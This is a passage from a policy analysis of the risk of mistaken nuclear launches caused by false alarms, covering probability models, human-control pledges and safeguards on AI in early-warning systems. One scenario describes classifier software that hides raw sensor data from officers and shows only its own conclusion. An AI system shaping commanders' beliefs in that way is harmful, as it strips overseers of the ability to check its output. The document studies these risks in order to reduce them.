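| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The Danger Calm range runs from one mistaken launch in 5,000 years to one in about 14 years, a 350-fold difference.

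Crises account for about half the Danger Calm risk, although they occupy less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The crisis inputs average one crisis in about 37 years, so a 1 per cent annual risk from crises implies that very roughly one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch.

The estimate for calm periods is easier to reconstruct, and little of it comes from evidence. For an event that had never happened, Barrett and colleagues initially treated every probability as equally likely, which gives an average failure rate of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a failure. If both countries held Threat Assessment Conferences, or the Russian equivalent, at the American rate, they would have had about 63 between them in the 37 years from 1975. The chance that the next one would go up to the leader is then about 1 in 65.

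The study had one case of a leader's decision in calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the average chance of a launch is one in three. Multiplying 1.7 alarms a year by 1/65 and 1/3 gives 0.9 per cent a year, close to the part of the study's total risk that comes from calm periods.

Halving the number of alarms barely changes this result. There would also be fewer examples of alarms that officers had stopped, so the estimated chance of their failing to stop the next one would almost double. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this offset. In the simplified version, the risk falls by only about 3 per cent, so the estimate depends mainly on how many years have passed without a disaster.

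The starting assumption matters much more. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to probabilities near zero and one, and cuts the estimate for calm periods from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If Yeltsin never considered a launch, as Podvig suspects, the Norwegian case should be removed. That would raise the estimated chance that a leader would fire from one in three to one in two, because the case is the model's only example of restraint.

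Other estimates seem to agree with a figure of about 1 per cent, but they add little confirmation. Barrett and colleagues cite one by Hellman of about 1 per cent a year, and *What Are the Odds* puts the chance of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, which is also about 1 per cent a year if the risk was constant. Both estimates include routes to war other than false alerts, and Barrett and colleagues took their own crisis frequency from Hellman.

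### The case for much lower odds

Sceptics can point out that all these models are weakest at the last step. No American alarm has led to a Missile Attack Conference, and the only publicly known claim that a false alarm brought a head of state close to a launch decision concerns Yeltsin and is disputed. A president can also refuse to launch on warning and rely on the submarines. If leaders refused 99 times in 100, the calm estimate above would fall from 0.9 to about 0.03 per cent a year.

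Podvig makes the strongest case that a false alert was unlikely to end in a Soviet launch. He calls the danger of the 1983 alarm "somewhat exaggerated", partly because Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Operators also expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which made a sudden attack hard to believe. He adds that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. If Russian leaders would never launch on warning, about half the risk in Barrett's model disappears, perhaps more, because in the model Russia has less time to decide than the United States.

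Podvig does not conclude that the risk is negligible, because he thinks complex systems can fail in ways that nobody predicts and secrecy limits what organisations learn from their mistakes. His reassurance is weakest in a crisis, when a sudden attack would seem more plausible.

### What the years without a launch can show

Barrett and colleagues checked their model against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If the annual chance of a mistaken launch had been above 8 per cent, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of going 37 years without one. By 2026 the run had reached 51 years, which lowers the 8 per cent limit to about 6 per cent.

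| Annual chance of a mistaken launch | Chance of 51 years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 19,467 (Marsh, two independent alarms) | 99.7% |
| 0.9% (Barrett, median) | 63% |
| 2% (Barrett, mean) | 36% |
| 6% | 4% |
| One launch a year on average (Marsh's limit for one sensor) | practically zero |

The record rules out serious false alarms routinely ending in launches. It is weak evidence for choosing between Marsh's figure and Barrett's, even though they differ by a factor of about 175. Fifty-one years without a launch are only 1.6 times as probable under the lower figure as under the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the lower figure a 61 per cent chance.

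Most of those years were also calm, so they are weak evidence about crises. If the Cuban missile crisis is the only comparable crisis, the same statistical test cannot rule out a chance of mistaken launch as high as 95 per cent per crisis. With three such crises, the upper limit would still be 63 per cent.

Near misses give some information about how often the early steps toward a launch occur. But each false alarm that officers stopped is evidence both that the system produces false alarms and that people can stop them. To judge which matters more, researchers would need to know how close each alarm came to deceiving the next person in the chain, and historians often disagree about that.

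### Where automation enters the calculation

Automation could change several inputs to Barrett's model, although the model has no variable for how much of the sorting a machine does. If software halved the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 to 1.75 minutes, the share of submarine alarms still unresolved after 3.25 minutes would fall from 40 to 16 per cent. If the same software processed the data from both kinds of sensor and raised the share of errors common to both from one in 1,000 to one in 100, double alarms would become almost ten times as frequent.

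If leaders trust a warning system more because it produces fewer false alarms, that trust could offset the reduction in risk. Podvig lists the Soviet system's poor reliability among the things that reduced the danger, because it made operators doubt what they saw. If a better classifier produced a tenth as many false alarms, but leaders were ten times as likely to launch in response to each one, the expected number of mistaken launches would not change.

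It is also uncertain whether better technology has reduced false alarms overall. One commenter on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that warning systems have grown into ever larger networks as their sensors have improved. NORAD could help settle the question by publishing its conference counts since 1983, but these would show only how often alarms begin and how far they go, not how a president would respond to one in a crisis.

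## Which rules and designs would protect the time to decide?

By mid-2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes statements from all of them except Israel and North Korea. The promises cover different parts of the path from detection to launch:

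| Statement | What must stay under human control | Steps it clearly covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice, order and execution; earlier steps only if they count as "critical" |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Order |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
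| China, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" and control the weapons systems | Order and execution |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Order |
| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice, order and execution |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Unclear, probably the order |

Pakistan supports the principle too, and Britain has separately promised "human political control" of its weapons at all times.

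Only the word "informing" could cover the warning system, and none of the statements lists the actions that count as critical. In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The May 2026 version includes "in all cases" but drops "all actions critical to", so one person somewhere between the sensor and the president might satisfy it. The change may just be loose drafting. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise targets, and an alert has no target.

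In the false alarm of 3 June 1980, a computer's unapproved messages and the military's standing rules set bomber crews and a command aircraft in motion. This could happen again without breaking the Biden–Xi understanding, because it involved no decision to use a nuclear weapon.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that any NC3 system with AI in it will remain under "human control and oversight", according to Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Early warning is part of NC3, so these policies would cover classification and escalation, but only in general terms.

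The resolution is not binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among those against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. A state could have voted against it without opposing human control, because the text also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use.

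Governments have reasons to keep their promises vague. Russia told the UN in 2024 that it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into agreements, because international law does not define them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that states may remain inclined to use more AI because it could give them an advantage over rivals.

Diplomacy in 2026 did little to fill the gaps. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome. In September, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, hoped that a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi would start turning the 2024 principle into concrete measures (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating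 the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). Two months later, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announced a project to look for measures that Beijing and Washington might accept, which suggests that most of this work had not yet begun. Perry World House thinks agreements that cover both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on either subject alone.

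### Checking an alert before it moves up

The most direct safeguard is to require independent confirmation before an alert reaches the next level. Higgins argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025) that decision-makers should always be able to check an AI's conclusion against another source. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data.

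Training two models on different data would protect against an error in one data set, but perhaps not against a mistaken belief that all the designers share. Falcone and colleagues point out that simulated attacks depend on intelligence about an adversary's missiles. A model trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Two models would probably make the same mistake if their designers had relied on the same intelligence.

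By Marsh's figures, a president facing an ICBM has time to wait for a second sensor to confirm the attack, but with a submarine-launched missile the wait might use up all the time available. The main objection to requiring confirmation is that an attacker who knows the rule can blind one kind of sensor first. A partial answer is to apply the rule only to the more dangerous steps. Officers could confer, and even bring in the president, after a warning from one sensor, but present no launch options until another kind had confirmed it. The United States would have to accept in advance that it would sometimes lose the option of launching on warning.

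Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants a "firebreak" so that AI that assists early warning has no physical connection to launch authority. This would take little effort, and by Marsh's account the American system already had such a separation in 1985. But the separation would not stop a person from ordering a launch because of a machine's false alarm.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a November article from the same center as Higgins's, Agahi (2026) is more hopeful about using AI for the check itself. AI could match launches to known missiles, as existing software does, and also spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. In 2024, the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi also warns that a model may detect a launch correctly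 but lack the political context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

Kimball stresses the errors that AI could add, while Agahi stresses the errors it could catch. Both can be right, depending on what the software replaces. A program that flags a faulty sensor adds a check if officers can still see the sensor's data. If the program discards the data without telling them, they can miss an attack, because a sensor that an enemy is jamming will also produce odd readings.

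### What the officers see

Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate a missile warning. He used to check such warnings against the raw data, but new software blocks his access to it and shows him only its conclusion. Shanahan thinks the most serious AI risks may come from machines shaping what commanders believe in this way, rather than from giving machines control of the weapons.

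One remedy is to show the evidence and its uncertainty beside the automated label. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) says that leaders must, at a minimum, know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

Showing raw data alone won't protect the time to decide. The military wants machine learning partly because there is too much data for people to read, and nobody can inspect the output of hundreds of sensors in two minutes. A better display might show what each kind of sensor has reported and which kinds have reported nothing. It could also separate "the radar is working properly" from "this is an attack", since "high confidence" could have meant either during the Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979.

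Changing a display costs little compared with building a satellite, though crews would need to practise with it. The stronger objection is that visible doubt could slow the response to a real attack. A commander may act on "high confidence" but hesitate over a screen showing that one sensor in three disagrees. That hesitation is useful in a false alarm but harmful in an attack, so changing the display, like changing a threshold, shifts the balance between the two errors.

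### Tracking thresholds and testing crews

Retraining a classifier can raise its false-alarm rate several times over even if the official cut-off stays the same. A log would make such changes visible. Each entry could record the old and new settings, who approved the change and why, and how many false alarms each version produces on the same archive of past events. Someone outside the unit would then review the log. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls more broadly for independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations.

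If the log leaked, an enemy could use it to plan an attack that stays below the threshold, as in Turner's example of 18 missiles. Review also delays urgent updates, such as those needed when an enemy deploys a new missile. The hardest case is a crisis, when commanders have the least time to ask permission and most want to relax the rules, as the 2011 regional warning instruction allowed. A sensible compromise would be to allow emergency changes, notify everyone who receives the alerts, and cancel the changes automatically after a fixed period unless a reviewer renews them.

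Supervisors could test whether officers recognise false alarms by inserting invented attacks into the data without telling the crew, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Recording the results would provide figures that nobody has now. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that crews wrongly confirm fewer than one false alarm in 100 would take about 300 trials without a single failure.

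Tests that inject simulated alarms would have to run on a separate copy of the system, with no connection to the nuclear forces, because the false alarm of November 1979 began with test data on live screens. If a crew faced twelve test alarms and one accidental alarm a year, 12 of every 13 alarms would be tests, and its officers might assume that a real attack was another test. Running the tests only during scheduled shifts at a training center would avoid this, but the officers would then know they were being tested and would probably be more alert than usual.

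### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation in Washington, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct regular fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent studies of how well nuclear weapons and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. They can lead to measures such as coded locks on weapons, or rules that no one person can launch alone.

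Senator Sam Nunn, who later co-founded NTI, initiated an American fail-safe review that reported in 1992, according to *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). In 2020, Nunn proposed that all nuclear-armed states hold such reviews. Congress required a new American review in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, and NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that it finished in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing.

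In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that the next fail-safe reviews must take AI into account. NTI thinks reviewers can no longer safely assume, as earlier reviewers could, that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, or that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It also doubts that promises of human control mean much if AI speeds up events so much that people must rely on it to keep up.

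The European Leadership Network proposes that reviewers check whether anyone could corrupt an AI system's data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. For alerts, reviewers could ask engineers to trace a false signal from the sensor to the president and show who could stop it at each point. That exercise might have found the unchecked line from NORAD's minicomputer to the other command posts before a chip failed.

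Reviews are slow compared with changes in AI. More than 30 years separated the last two American reviews, and the second ended before today's strongest models existed. NTI proposes repeating them periodically, which requires officials to keep giving outsiders access to very secret systems. Officials can also ignore the findings, and reviewers can miss faults, much as NORAD's precautions did in March 1980.

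A country can review its own system without negotiating with anyone, which NTI counts as a major advantage. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) puts more weight on agreements, arguing that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them. A secret review gives rivals little reassurance, but a treaty on software would be very hard to verify. The European Leadership Network would start with national reviews and voluntary exchanges while treaty talks continue. That order seems right, because a government that has not mapped its own use of AI can hardly promise others how it will limit that use.

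### Giving the other side less to fear

A state could make its protective actions less alarming to an adversary by choosing ones that are harder to see. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a president who doubted a warning could ready the submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground. But an attack might then destroy the bombers, and an adversary that discovered hidden preparations might find them more threatening than open ones.

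Taking fewer unnecessary actions is a safer improvement. After June 1980, under most conditions, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data before alerting the bomber crews. In November 1979, officers had noticed a mismatch between the two within a minute. A one-minute delay is worth accepting to avoid sending crews to their aircraft on a false alarm, except perhaps when a submarine fires from close to the coast.

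Governments can also tell each other what to expect. The European Leadership Network recommends launch notifications, advance notice of major exercises, regularly tested hotlines, and agreed procedures for reporting incidents that involve AI. A notification prevents a false alarm if it reaches the people watching the screens, but Norway's in 1995 probably did not reach them. Software could compare each new track with a shared list of announced launches, much as the DEW Line's stations compared aircraft with flight plans.

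An attacker could announce a test and launch an attack instead, so a launch notification can lower suspicion of a single missile on the announced path but should never cancel an alert by itself. Shared sensor data would be more informative, because each side could see whether the other's satellites had detected the same launch. But sharing it would also reveal what those satellites can and can't detect, and in a crisis both sides might distrust each other's data. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a joint center in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but never opened it.

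These exchanges would help most when officers mistake real rockets for weapons. None of them would have prevented the false alarms caused by NORAD's computers.

### Removing the deadline

The proposals so far make better use of the available minutes, but dropping launch on warning would remove the need to decide within them. A president who had ruled it out could wait to see whether any warheads exploded, and a false alarm would end by itself when none did. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

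The European Leadership Network recommends de-alerting, or lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that a launch takes longer. If crews stored warheads away from their missiles, for example, no leader could launch within minutes. But in a crisis, each side might hurry to restore its forces, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. A policy of waiting avoids that race because the missiles stay ready, but a frightened president could quickly abandon the policy.

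Falcone and colleagues propose "decide under attack", an idea they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could respond to a warning by ordering a retaliatory strike that would take place only after a delay. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike. If the president died or lost communications, the forces would carry it out.

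Falcone and colleagues argue that a delayed order would deter two kinds of attacker. A major power might combine a real strike with false data, hoping that a confused president would fail to respond, but the delayed order would still take effect. Terrorists might fake an attack to provoke a war, but the delay would give officers time to expose the fake. Falcone and colleagues admit that an enemy could fool several systems, prompt the delayed order and cut communications before the president could cancel it. They reply that if the attack were false, other means of communication would probably still work.

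That reply doesn't fully answer the problem, because losing contact with the president while a delayed order is pending would lead to a launch, whereas today nothing is launched without a president's order. The chance to cancel could also make presidents more willing to give the order. If they became ten times as likely to order a strike on a false alarm, cancellation would have to work more than nine times in ten for mistaken launches to become rarer. Falcone and colleagues mention confirmed impacts as one kind of evidence to wait for. Requiring them before a launch, as in the Soviet Perimeter system, would remove much of this danger.

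Kimball and Falcone et al. both want to end the rush to retaliate, but for nearly opposite reasons. Kimball calls deterrence "a scheme for making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable", while Falcone et al. want to slow retaliation down so that it is more certain.

Critics of all these changes fear that a slower response invites attack. Lowther and Williams, for example, warn that Russia could attack the silos in waves. The strength of this objection depends on what would survive, and Montoya and Kemp estimate that the United States could still retaliate with more than 1,000 warheads. Launch on warning would make the difference only if an attacker were willing to accept that retaliation but not the additional missiles from the silos, which is possible but unlikely. The objection is stronger for a country that keeps most of its weapons in silos or whose submarines are easy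 to find.

An American decision to wait would prevent only mistaken American launches, which account for at most about half of the combined American and Russian risk in Barrett's model. Russia and China could each make the same choice without an agreement, but they would need to trust that enough of their forces would survive.
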